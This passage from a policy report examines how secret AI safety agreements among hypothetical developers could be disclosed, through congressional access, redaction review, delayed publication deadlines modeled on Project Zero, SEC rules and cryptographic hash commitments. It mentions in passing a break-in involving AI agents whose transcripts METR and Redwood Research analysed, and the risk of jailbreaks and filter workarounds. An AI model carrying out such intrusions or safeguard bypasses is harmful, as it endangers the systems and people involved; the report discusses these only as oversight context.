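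The same thing could happen with safety agreements. If the Justice Department published redacted notifications and reporters kept identifying the models involved, officials might respond by publishing nothing. They would have less freedom to do so if Congress specified in the statute what a public notice must contain. FERC and NERC's staffs could change course in 13 months because no law required them to publish the names.

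### How long each check takes

The table compares the checkers by their powers and by how long they took in the cases above.

| Checker | Access to the full text | Power to order release | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Attorney General | Only on demand | No express power, but can seek penalties | No deadline for checking |
| METR at Anthropic | Broad, but Anthropic could refuse requests | None | 85 days from arrival to publication |
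| Federal court | Can read the records in private | Yes | 84 days from request to complete refusal, and probably much longer to a ruling |

The 60-day delay would end before the slower checks produced anything. If a reporter requested the notification on March 1 and the government answered as quickly as it answered Protect Democracy, the reporter would receive a refusal on May 24, more than three weeks after the delay was supposed to end. A ruling would take much longer. In *James Madison Project v. Office of Director* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in March of that year on a case filed in 2022. The D.C. Circuit's 2025 opinion concerned requests a privacy group filed in January 2020. Both cases involved intelligence agencies, whose records may take longer to review than a short notification.

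By then the redacted facts would probably have lost most of their value to an attacker, since other developers tend to catch up within a year. The ruling could still help antitrust plaintiffs if it came within the four years they ordinarily have to sue.

An outside reviewer could work faster, especially if it already had access when the delay began. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity and published their analysis within roughly six weeks, according to Protect Democracy. At that speed, a reviewer could report on Alder's redactions in mid-April, while customers were still waiting for the model. The review would take a lot of staff time. METR's work at Anthropic took about 28 weeks of one person's time, and a coordinated delay would involve at least two companies.

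Of these checkers, only the outside reviewer is likely to catch excessive redaction before a short delay ends, but it cannot make the companies publish anything. Congress could give it some leverage by letting it send the Justice Department a list of the redactions it disputed. The department would have two weeks to uphold each one in writing or release the passage. Anyone could then challenge the department's decision in court, where the judge could read the reviewer's expert objection alongside the government's explanation. The objection would matter in court only if the statute let the judge consider whether a passage was dangerous, rather than protecting the entire notification under Exemption 3.

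## Reporting to Congress

Members of Congress can read documents that the public cannot, and unlike outside reviewers, they can change the law. An antitrust exemption could therefore keep a safety agreement out of the *Federal Register* but still require officials to show it to Congress.

Officials can send Congress a copy of each agreement, which shows what the companies promised, and let committees attend the companies' meetings and read the records to see what they did. Officials can also send a regular report, with secret details in a classified annex. Congress can give itself time to disapprove a plan before the companies gain any antitrust protection.

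### The oil emergency law of 1975

The oil emergency law that Congress passed alongside the 1975 changes to section 708 gives its committees unusually broad access. Under the U.S. Code's *International voluntary agreements*, oil companies have a defense against antitrust suits if they follow an approved plan for carrying out the International Energy Agency's emergency measures.

Officials must tell congressional committees about each meeting and its agenda in advance. The public can normally attend, but the president can close most meetings after finding that wider disclosure would harm "the foreign policy interests of the United States." Officials must still admit the committees' representatives to closed meetings. They must also let the committees see all transcripts, records and agreements, and hand over any required transcript within 14 days of the meeting.

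The law also requires a full record of any other communication in which companies develop or carry out an agreement. Under a similar AI law, if Alder phoned Birch and asked it to wait another month, there would have to be a record of the call that a committee could read. The 14-day deadline, however, covers only transcripts.

Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar agreed to their 60-day delay at a closed meeting on March 1. A committee would have the transcript by March 15, with 46 days of the delay left. If the three had also discussed subscription prices, the committee could demand an explanation from the Attorney General before the models were released.

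The Attorney General decides whether to approve an oil plan, but the FTC must publish its own view in the *Federal Register*, so the public can see whether the two disagree. Both must also report to Congress on how the agreements affect competition and small businesses. The law lets them report at "such intervals as are appropriate," so a committee cannot point to a missed deadline.

### Ninety days to disapprove

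In 1985 Congress added a waiting period for certain oil-sharing activities. The Secretary of Energy sends Congress the plan, and the companies gain their defense for those activities after 90 days unless Congress has enacted a joint resolution of disapproval. The wait ends early if either chamber votes down such a resolution. A senator who supported the plan could therefore introduce a resolution of disapproval, hoping it would quickly fail.

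A committee chair who favored the companies could not easily block the resolution in the Senate. After 20 days, senators can move to take it away from the committee, and the law limits the final debate to ten hours. But the law sets no similar procedure for the House, where a resolution could fail without a vote.

Congress would have difficulty blocking the plan even if both chambers voted to disapprove it. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one chamber cannot overrule an executive decision by itself, so the resolution has to go to the president. A president whose Secretary of Energy had proposed the plan would probably veto the resolution. If everyone voted, overriding the veto would take 290 representatives and 67 senators.

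The wait would also be too long for the three developers. If officials sent Congress their plan on March 1, the 90 days would end on May 30, a month after the delay was supposed to end. Days when either chamber is away for more than three days don't count, so a two-week break in April would push the date to June 13.

As with section 708, a standing plan sent to Congress in advance would avoid this problem. Debating the plan would also be less risky if no model had yet failed a test. The text of an oil resolution identifies the plan only by the date Congress received it, so the text of an AI resolution could reveal just as little. But senators would have to be careful what they said in the debate, or debate in secret.

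### What regular reports count

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives Congress less access than the oil law. It requires the official in charge of an agreement to tell Congress the time, place and nature of each meeting held to carry it out. But it gives committees no special right to attend closed meetings and sets no deadline for sending them transcripts.

Congress gets two reports on the agreements at least once a year. The Attorney General reports on whether the agreements threaten competition or small businesses. The official in charge describes each agreement and what it has contributed to national defense. The law does not require officials to publish either report.

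Congress can publish such a report itself. In 1955 it told the Attorney General to report on these agreements at least every three months. The Senate Banking and Currency Committee's *Review Of voluntary agreements program under Defense production act* (1959) is one such report. It is dated May 8, and the committee printed it three weeks later. The main text is only six pages long.

Officials who run an agreement have a reason to describe it favorably, so Congress may need someone else to check. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), asked participants in the 2020 pandemic agreement how useful it had been. FEMA officials and industry representatives said the agreement came too late to make a meaningful difference and duplicated other work. According to GAO's *Defense Production Act*, FEMA started work on the agreement in April but held the first meeting to carry it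 out in October. GAO published the report in June 2025, almost five years after the agreement took effect.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 requires the inspectors general of seven agencies to report jointly to Congress every two years. Inspectors general are more independent than the officials running the program. They count the threat indicators that companies and agencies share through a government system, the security clearances agencies authorize so that private companies can receive secret warnings, and the times prosecutors use the shared information.

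The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) found that information sharing had improved over two years and that agencies had adequate policies. It found no known harm to privacy and made no recommendations. The report is unclassified, but it opens with a warning that anyone who shares it without permission may face penalties. Inspectors general have still posted it on their public websites.

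The word "improved" means little without a starting point. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that an earlier audit of the same sharing system found that the number of participants had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that the sharing of threat indicators had fallen by 93 percent. If sharing had then tripled, it would still have been only about a fifth of its 2020 level. The audit attributed much of the decline to one federal agency that had stopped sharing over security concerns, but it didn't name the agency or explain the concerns, so readers couldn't tell whom to press for a solution.

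The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. Its annual report to Congress has two versions, one of them classified. The classified version must include any recommendation by the committee that the president block a deal, and members of Congress can ask for a briefing on the recommendation.

In the public version for 2025, CFIUS counted 207 full notices and 140 shorter declarations. It investigated 114 of the notices and adopted conditions or other protective measures for 25. The public version does not name the companies, because even the fact that a company has filed is confidential. It describes the conditions only by type, such as keeping computer networks separate or limiting contact between an American company and its foreign investor. But the law requires a public announcement if the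 president decides to block a deal.

Many of the figures required in the public version measure how quickly officials work. For example, CFIUS took an average of 30.1 days to assess a declaration. This figure is useful to investors but doesn't show whether the conditions protected anyone. An AI report with similar figures could show that officials read every notice within four days, but not whether any delay was justified.

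Even reports that arrive on time can be too late for a 60-day delay. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's web page *Interagency Joint Report on the Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) dates the latest joint report December 18, 2025, exactly on the deadline, but that report covered events as old as January 2023. The same office's page for the previous report, *Joint Report on the Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2024), gives a date of January 5, 2024, 18 days late. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Releases CFIUS Annual Report for 2025* announced the public version of the foreign investment report in August 2026.

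The table applies these schedules to a delay that the three developers agreed to on March 1, 2027, and that ended on April 30.

| Schedule | Who would learn of the delay | When |
|---|---|---|
| Oil law transcripts | Congressional committees | By March 15, 2027 |
| Section 708 annual reports | Congress | By about March 2028 |
| Foreign investment report | The public | About August 2028 |
| 2015 act report | Congress and the public | December 2029 |

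On the slowest schedule, customers would have about 16 months left to sue for damages. The 2015 act may expire before that report is produced. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the act's protections through 2035.

### Could the Justice Department refuse a committee?

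FOIA gives agencies no authority to withhold records from Congress, but the executive branch has generally applied this rule only to the two chambers and their committees. A member who requests records individually may therefore get no more than any other requester would. Giving a record to Congress also does not make it public. In *Murphy v. Department of the Army* (1979), the D.C. Circuit held that the Army could still withhold a memorandum from the public after giving it to a congressman.

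The Justice Department could cite the July bill's "used solely" clause to refuse to show a committee Alder's notice. The committee could reply that showing it a document is not "using" the document, and that Congress would have said so plainly if it had meant to limit its own oversight. Both readings of the clause are plausible.

*Title 50* of the U.S. Code forbids officials to publish what companies file with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), but expressly allows disclosure to Congress and its committees. Certain members can also ask for a briefing once CFIUS has finished with a deal. Members and their staff must keep the information as confidential as officials must. If business secrets can be linked to a particular company, officials may give them only to a committee that promises confidentiality, unless the company agrees otherwise in writing.

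An AI law with these rules could let a committee read the full notice and brief other members without disclosing Alder's trade secrets.

### Who could read and understand it

If officials put the notice in a classified annex, few congressional staff could read it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), each House member may have at most two personal staff with security clearances. Senators have the same basic limit, but those on certain committees, such as Armed Services, may have one more, and party leaders can waive the limit. House members' personal staff cannot access sensitive compartmented information, a category that protects intelligence sources and methods. If the annex described a foreign plot to steal Alder's model, a representative might have to rely on committee staff to interpret it.

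Members of Congress who are allowed to read secret information may not be able to evaluate it without expert help. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, learned about a secret surveillance program and wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and could not properly evaluate the program without consulting staff. A member reading Alder's biology results alone would have much the same problem. The law could let each committee choose a technical adviser with a security clearance, or have GAO examine the evidence on the committee's behalf.

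House members and employees swear not to disclose classified information, but the oath does not cover a notice that is confidential but unclassified. A House aide who gave Dogwood such a notice might therefore break a promise to the committee without breaking the oath. Senators take no secrecy oath, although their staff must sign nondisclosure agreements to get a clearance. The foreign investment law requires everyone in Congress who receives information under it to keep it confidential, whether or not it is classified.

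### Leaks, and secrets that members cannot repeat

The more people read a notice, the more likely one of them is to leak it. If each reader independently had a 0.5 percent chance of leaking it, the risk would be about 4 percent with eight readers and 18 percent with 40. The true rate is unknown, but officials already restrict access to some secrets for this reason. They can limit reports on certain covert operations to the "Gang of Eight," made up of the party leaders in each chamber and the top two members of each intelligence committee.

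The chairs and senior minority members of the two judiciary committees would be better suited than that group to look for a cartel, because their committees handle antitrust law. There are also only four of them.

Staff who leak classified information can lose their clearances or their jobs, and the ethics committees can investigate members who leak it. Companies might still worry that a member would read out a notice on the floor, because the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate. Any punishment would have to come from their own chamber.

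Members of Congress usually keep the secrets they are told and find that they can do little with them. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that the government had a secret interpretation of the Patriot Act that Americans would be angry to learn about. He could not say what it was, and Congress extended the relevant powers. The public learned of the interpretation in June 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about the mass collection of telephone records. Congress ended that program two years later.

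A member who suspected that Alder's delay was a pretext could question officials in a closed hearing, ask the Attorney General to seek an injunction, or propose a narrower exemption. But the member could not tell Dogwood or Alder's subscribers that they might have grounds to sue. To resolve this kind of conflict, the Senate Intelligence Committee can vote to publish classified information, and if the president objects, the full Senate can decide. An AI law could give the judiciary committees a similar power to publish notices, perhaps limited to passages that reveal nothing about how to misuse a model.

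### A public report about one agreement

A yearly public report could give outsiders some information without waiting for a vote. If the agreement between Alder, Birch and Cedar was the only one that year, the report might read:

> The department received one notice last year of a coordinated delay by three companies. The notice concerned biological weapons, and the average delay was 60 days. The department did not seek an injunction.

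The report doesn't name anyone, but with only one agreement, the average is the exact length of the delay. Suppose only five developers could have built such a model: Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood and Elm. There are ten possible groups of three signers. If Dogwood and Elm never went 60 days without releasing an advanced model, a reader could rule them out and identify the other three. Dogwood would start with only four possible groups, because it would know that it hadn't signed. With 30 developers, there would be 4,060 possible groups, and many more companies would have gone 60 days without a release.

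Section 708 agreements are also few. GAO found that only two agencies used them from 2018 to 2024. The Transportation Department had two with shipping companies, and FEMA had the pandemic agreement. The Federal Register's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* later cleared the way for one proposed by the Energy Department. Anyone who follows the subject could name all four from a table that gave only the agencies and the number of agreements. Identifying them does no harm because the agreements are public.

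A report on hundreds of cases can still have categories that contain only one case. CFIUS lists a single notice from a Greek investor in 2025, and another table shows that it was in wholesale trade, retail trade or transportation. Someone who knew that a Greek company had bought an American shipping business that year could guess that the company had filed a notice, even though the filing is confidential.

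Officials could withhold small numbers, but readers can sometimes recover them by subtraction. If a report gave a total of four notices and listed three about cyberattacks, readers would know that the fourth concerned something else, even if the report left out the number about biological weapons. Ranges hide small numbers better. Since 2015, federal law has let technology companies publish the number of national security demands they receive in ranges such as 0 to 499. A range that starts at zero hides whether there were any notices, so a hostile state could not learn from the report that a developer had reached a dangerous capability.

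A safer report might read:

> The department received between zero and four notices of coordinated delays last year. It knows of no delay that continued past the end date in its notice. No delay lasted more than a week unless technical experts from outside the Antitrust Division had first examined the evidence for it. The department did not seek an injunction.

All of this could be true in a year without any agreements, so it would not reveal that Alder had a dangerous model. But if the three developers had withheld their models until August, the department could not truthfully have written the second sentence. To make that sentence reliable, the law would have to require companies to report when a delay ended, which the July bill does not do.

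The names, test results and actual dates would go in a classified annex, which the law should require whenever there is an agreement to describe. The U.S. Code provides that certain reports to Congress on leaks of classified information "may have a classified annex." If this law used the same wording, officials could send Congress only the public paragraph. A member who had read the annex could check the public report against it and publicly identify any false sentence without revealing which companies had agreed to the delay.

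## Publishing later, and proving what was filed

A law can also keep part of a notification secret for a limited time. The secrecy can end on a fixed date, such as a year after filing, or after an event, such as the repair of a weakness or the release of a model. A fixed date is easy to enforce, but it may come while the information is still dangerous or long after it has become harmless. Waiting for an event can match the danger more closely, but somebody has to decide whether the event has happened, and the company that wants secrecy may control when it happens. If Alder's test results stayed secret until it released the model, Alder could hide them forever by never releasing it. A law can prevent this by requiring publication after the event or on a final date, whichever comes first.

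### Deadlines for software flaws

Computer security researchers have the most experience with delayed publication. When they find a flaw in a program, its maker needs time to write a fix, and users need time to install it. Publishing the flaw too early helps attackers, but if nobody ever publishes it, the maker has less reason to hurry.

For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors choose when details of a software flaw were published. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. The team instead gave vendors 90 days to release a patch. From 2021, under its *90+30 policy*, it kept this deadline but published the details 30 days after a patch came out, so if a vendor released one on day 47, the team published on day 77. If there was no patch by day 90, the team usually published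 anyway, though it could allow 14 more days for a patch that was nearly ready.

Vendors usually met the deadline. Of 1,927 flaws the team reported between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the 14-day grace period. The team published the other 60, about 3 percent, before users could get a patch. Project Zero found that one vendor's response time improved by 40 percent over seven years. Vendors may have been getting faster anyway, so the deadline may not explain all of the improvement.

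On November 13, 2026, the team stopped tying publication to an event and kept only a fixed date. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that the team would publish details 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not a patch exists. The period falls to 60 days on February 2, 2027, and to 30 days on January 3, 2028. If Alder, Birch and Cedar sign their agreement on March 1, 2027, and the team reports a flaw that day, it will publish the details on April 30, the day the companies' delay is due to end.

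AI is the reason for the change. Attackers who use language models find flaws faster, so they are more likely to discover one before the vendor has fixed it. They can also work out almost at once what a patch repairs, which makes a 30-day wait after the patch nearly useless. With AI, the team now finds several flaws a week in programs where it once found a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate with vendors over whether each one is fixed. Silvanovich says the team is shortening the deadline gradually because vendors warned that a sudden change would expose users to unrepaired flaws and that vendors with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying.

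The Justice Department would probably receive only a few notices of coordinated delays, so it could check whether an event had happened. But keeping a jailbreak secret would lose value just as quickly, because criminals could discover it independently by having AI agents attack models already on sale.

### What publication did to repairs and attacks

Publishing a software flaw seems to make vendors fix it sooner. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, studied records from CERT, a center that coordinates responses to security flaws, and SecurityFocus, a public database. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. However, the flaws were not published at random, so some of this difference may reflect the kind of flaw that people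 published early.

Publication also attracts attackers. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) examined traffic to 14 honeypots, which are computers that nobody has a legitimate reason to contact. They looked for attempts to exploit 328 randomly chosen flaws during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. Attackers tried to exploit only 44 of the flaws.

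The researchers first compared changes in attacks on published flaws with changes in attacks on flaws that were still secret, and concluded that publication without a patch added 0.74 attacks per computer per day. This figure appears to rest partly on a sign error. The study's averages show attacks on published flaws falling from 2.24 to 0.28 a day between the third and fourth periods, but the researchers counted this as an increase. Correcting the error would reduce the estimate to about 0.25.

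The more careful analysis, which compared attacks on the same flaw over time, found an increase of 0.11 attacks a day, or about one extra attack every nine days. Secrecy did not offer full protection, because attackers were exploiting some flaws before anyone had published them.

When a flaw became public without a patch, the first attack came after an average of 40 days, compared with only 16 days when a patch came out at the same time, probably because attackers learned from the patch. Silvanovich now considers it reasonable, if imperfect, to assume that this delay is zero.

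These numbers are a poor guide to what a hostile state would do with Alder's filing. Honeypots mostly record attackers who try many computers indiscriminately, and Arora and colleagues note that honeypots cannot show attacks aimed at a particular organization. The studies are more relevant to a weakness that several developers share. If Dogwood's model had the same weakness as Alder's, and someone had warned Dogwood privately before publication, a publication date would give Dogwood a reason to repair it.

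### When nobody uses the system yet

Sometimes there is nothing to repair before publication. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, and was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos model found the attack in about 60 hours. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break.

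Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies to the US government and companies in the industry. It then published the full method with working demonstration code. This was safe because nobody had deployed HAWK, so there were no users to protect or software to change. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) also calls HAWK experimental. Waiting longer would mainly have increased the risk that someone would adopt HAWK without knowing about the weakness.

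Developers could treat a planned safeguard the same way. If Birch found a way around a filter that no company had installed yet, it could publish the method at once, as long as the method didn't also work on filters already in use. Alder's biology results are different even though its model is unreleased, because readers might use the results to get similar help from other models, and a thief might steal Alder's model. Anthropic leaves open what researchers should do when AI finds a weakness in a cryptographic system that people already depend on.

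### What listed companies must tell investors

An antitrust exemption does not change a company's duties to its investors. US securities law requires a listed company to report regularly, report certain events promptly, and disclose enough to keep its statements from being misleading, though it does not require the company to announce every important fact immediately. These disclosure duties often depend on whether a fact is material, meaning there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

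In the earlier example, the 60-day delay cost Alder $300 million. If Alder's annual revenue were $60 billion, the loss would be 0.5 percent of it, and Alder might reasonably decide that the delay was not material. If its revenue were $3 billion, the loss would be 10 percent, and investors would want to know about it.

The agreement itself might also require a report. A listed company that enters into a material agreement outside the ordinary course of business must file a Form 8-K within four business days, giving the date, the parties and the main terms. If this rule covered the agreement of March 1, 2027, the public could read about it by March 5, even though the July bill would keep the companies' notice secret. The filing would also identify Birch and Cedar, even if neither was a listed company.

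The securities rules may change. In January 2026 the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began a wider review of Regulation S-K, which governs much of what companies put in their regular reports. But in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins (2026) says the aim is to require material information and avoid immaterial information, and an expensive delay would still be material.

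The SEC already has a way to postpone one kind of disclosure. A listed company must normally report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The Attorney General can postpone the report by notifying the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The law firm Paul, Weiss sets out the periods:

| Postponement | Maximum length | Total so far | Risk required |
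|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days | National security or public safety |
| Second | 30 days | 60 days | National security or public safety |
| Third | 60 days | 120 days | National security only |
| Any further delay | Set by the SEC | No fixed limit | The SEC must issue its own order |

The Department of Justice (2023) tells companies to contact the FBI immediately and explain concisely why disclosure would be dangerous. Peirce (2023), an SEC commissioner, objected that getting approval within four days would be "quite a feat." However, *Cybersecurity* (2024), a post on a securities law blog, cites a Wall Street Journal report that companies and the government had used the procedure "several times" in its first six months.

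If a spy stole Alder's model, Alder could ask for a postponement under this rule. A failed biology test is not a cybersecurity incident, so the Attorney General could not use the rule to postpone a report about the agreement to delay the model. Unless the government had classified the information, Alder would have to ask the SEC for an exemption. If Congress wants any part of a safety agreement to stay secret, it needs to coordinate the antitrust law with the securities rules. It could, for example, extend the postponement procedure to safety agreements.

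### Committing to a filing without revealing it

If the government publishes a filing a year late, readers may wonder whether someone changed it in the meantime. A cryptographic commitment lets them check. It relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The widely used SHA-256 produces 64 characters. Changing "60 days" to "90 days" in a filing would produce a completely different string.

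The three developers could commit to their filing as follows:

1. They generate a long random value, join it to the filing and run the combined text through SHA-256.
2. They send the filing, the random value and the resulting hash to the Justice Department, which repeats the calculation to check that they match.
3. The department publishes the hash with the date, but keeps the filing and the random value secret.
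4. When the secrecy ends, the department publishes the filing and the random value. Anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the hash published at the start.

Nobody knows a practical way to make two different texts with the same SHA-256 hash, so neither the companies nor the department could substitute another filing. That might change, since Anthropic reports that its model slightly improved attacks on SHA-1, an older hash function. As a precaution, the department could publish two hashes of each filing, using functions with different designs.

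The random value matters because a short notice in standard wording has few possible contents. If a notice gives only the parties, the type of risk and the length of the delay, there are 10,800 possible notices, based on the ten possible groups of signers in the earlier example, the July bill's six risk categories and 180 possible lengths. Without the random value, a spy could hash all of them on an ordinary computer in less than a second and see which one matched. If the companies add a 256-bit random value, the spy would also have to guess which of about 10⁷⁷ values they used, which is impossible in practice.

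If the whole filing had a single hash, readers would need the complete text to check it, so they couldn't verify passages the department released early. The companies should therefore hash each field separately, together with its own random value. Without the random value, someone could work out a field with few possible entries, such as the length of the delay, by hashing each possibility.

Publishing a hash still reveals that a filing exists, which could lead a hostile state to suspect that a model has failed a test. To prevent this, the department could publish a set of hashes every Monday. In weeks without a filing, it would hash the words "no notice" with fresh random values, and outsiders could not tell the difference until the department released the texts.

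A commitment cannot prove that the filing was true or complete. The hash would still match if Alder had invented its test results before filing them, or if the companies had left out a side agreement on subscription prices. Companies could also file several versions and later point to the most convenient one, so the department should number every filing and eventually publish them all. It should also keep its own copy of each random value, because nobody can check the text against the hash without that value.

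A commitment would make it harder to lie about what the companies had filed, because readers could eventually check public statements against the original text. An outside reviewer checking redactions could also confirm that the companies had provided the same text they filed.

### A release date for each field

The schedule below applies these ideas to the eight fields of the hypothetical notice, assuming the companies file it on March 1, 2027. The department would publish each field after the event in the second column or on the date in the third, whichever came first.

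| Field | Event | Final date |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | None | March 8, 2027 |
| Date | None | March 8, 2027 |
| Risk | None | March 8, 2027 |
| Evidence | A developer outside the group releases a model that exceeds the same threshold | March 1, 2028 |
| Scope of the restriction | None | March 8, 2027 |
| Duration | The delay ends | May 30, 2027 |
| Security measures | 30 days pass after Alder moves or deletes the model | March 1, 2030 |
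| Conditions for ending | None | March 8, 2027 |

Project Zero has tried a similar split. The team explains that in 2025 it began announcing within a week that it had reported a flaw, while keeping the details secret until later. It hoped this would help other companies that needed to prepare fixes. Willis (2025) had found that even after one company fixes a flaw in shared software, others that build products with that software may not have passed the fix on to users. An early notice of the companies' agreement could similarly prompt Dogwood to test its own model for biology-related dangers.

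The comparison is limited because a hostile state would learn much more from early publication than an attacker learns from the news that someone has found a software flaw. All complex software has flaws, but few developers have a model that can help make a biological weapon. Congress could postpone publishing the first group of fields until the delay ended, but customers would learn nothing in the meantime. If one of the companies was listed, investors might get the same information by March 5 anyway.

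Withholding the duration makes it harder for Dogwood to time its own launch around the delay. The final date of May 30 prevents the companies from hiding an overrun. If they were still withholding their models then, customers would see that the delay should have ended a month earlier.

The evidence would stay secret for at most a year because other developers would probably have caught up by then. CAISI could test new models to see whether one had exceeded the threshold. The entry gives only the results of the biology tests. The test questions and the model's answers might remain dangerous for decades, so this schedule would not suit them.

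The final date for the security measures would give Alder a reason to change its arrangements within three years, much as Project Zero's deadlines encourage vendors to write patches. All the dates fall within the four-year period in which antitrust plaintiffs can ordinarily sue.

The department should be able to publish sooner if all the companies agree or the information is already public. The July bill doesn't allow early publication in either case. Project Zero makes both exceptions for software flaws, though a vendor's request is enough by itself.

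### Would officials extend every deadline?

A company that dislikes a publication date can ask for more time, and officials have a reason to agree because they risk less by withholding information than by releasing it. With enough extensions, information that was meant to stay secret for a year could stay secret permanently.

Project Zero has largely avoided this. It lists only 10 extensions among 2,103 cases and gives the length of each in days. They arose from five episodes, including Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in computer processors that the team kept secret for 216 days. But the short grace period became routine. Vendors fixed 238 of the 298 flaws that remained after 90 days within the next 14 days. The team has now abolished the grace period.

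A government office might enforce publication deadlines less strictly than Project Zero, whose researchers want to publish their discoveries. An official at the Justice Department gains nothing by releasing Alder's test results, so the law would have to make extensions difficult even for an official willing to grant them.

The SEC's rule for cybersecurity incidents does this by ending the delay unless the Attorney General extends it. According to the law firm Hunton, a company must file its report within four business days if the Attorney General refuses an extension or doesn't answer before the current period ends. If Congress applied the same rule and periods to the schedule above, Alder would have to request a first extension before March 1, 2028, and the department would publish the evidence if nobody approved the extension. Even with all three extensions, the evidence would become public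 by June 29, 2028, unless a different agency agreed to keep it secret.

The department should also publish each extension, naming the field, the reason and the new date. Reporters could then see whether the department ever refused an extension, and a company left out of the agreement could challenge a reason that no longer made sense. Readers could use the original hash to check that nobody had changed the text while it was withheld.

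Some information is too dangerous to publish automatically. An official's missed deadline could release instructions for making a pathogen. Congress could exclude a short list of such material from the publication schedule, but companies would then have a reason to claim the exclusion for passages that were merely embarrassing. A technical reviewer from outside the companies would need to read each excluded passage and confirm that it belonged on the list.
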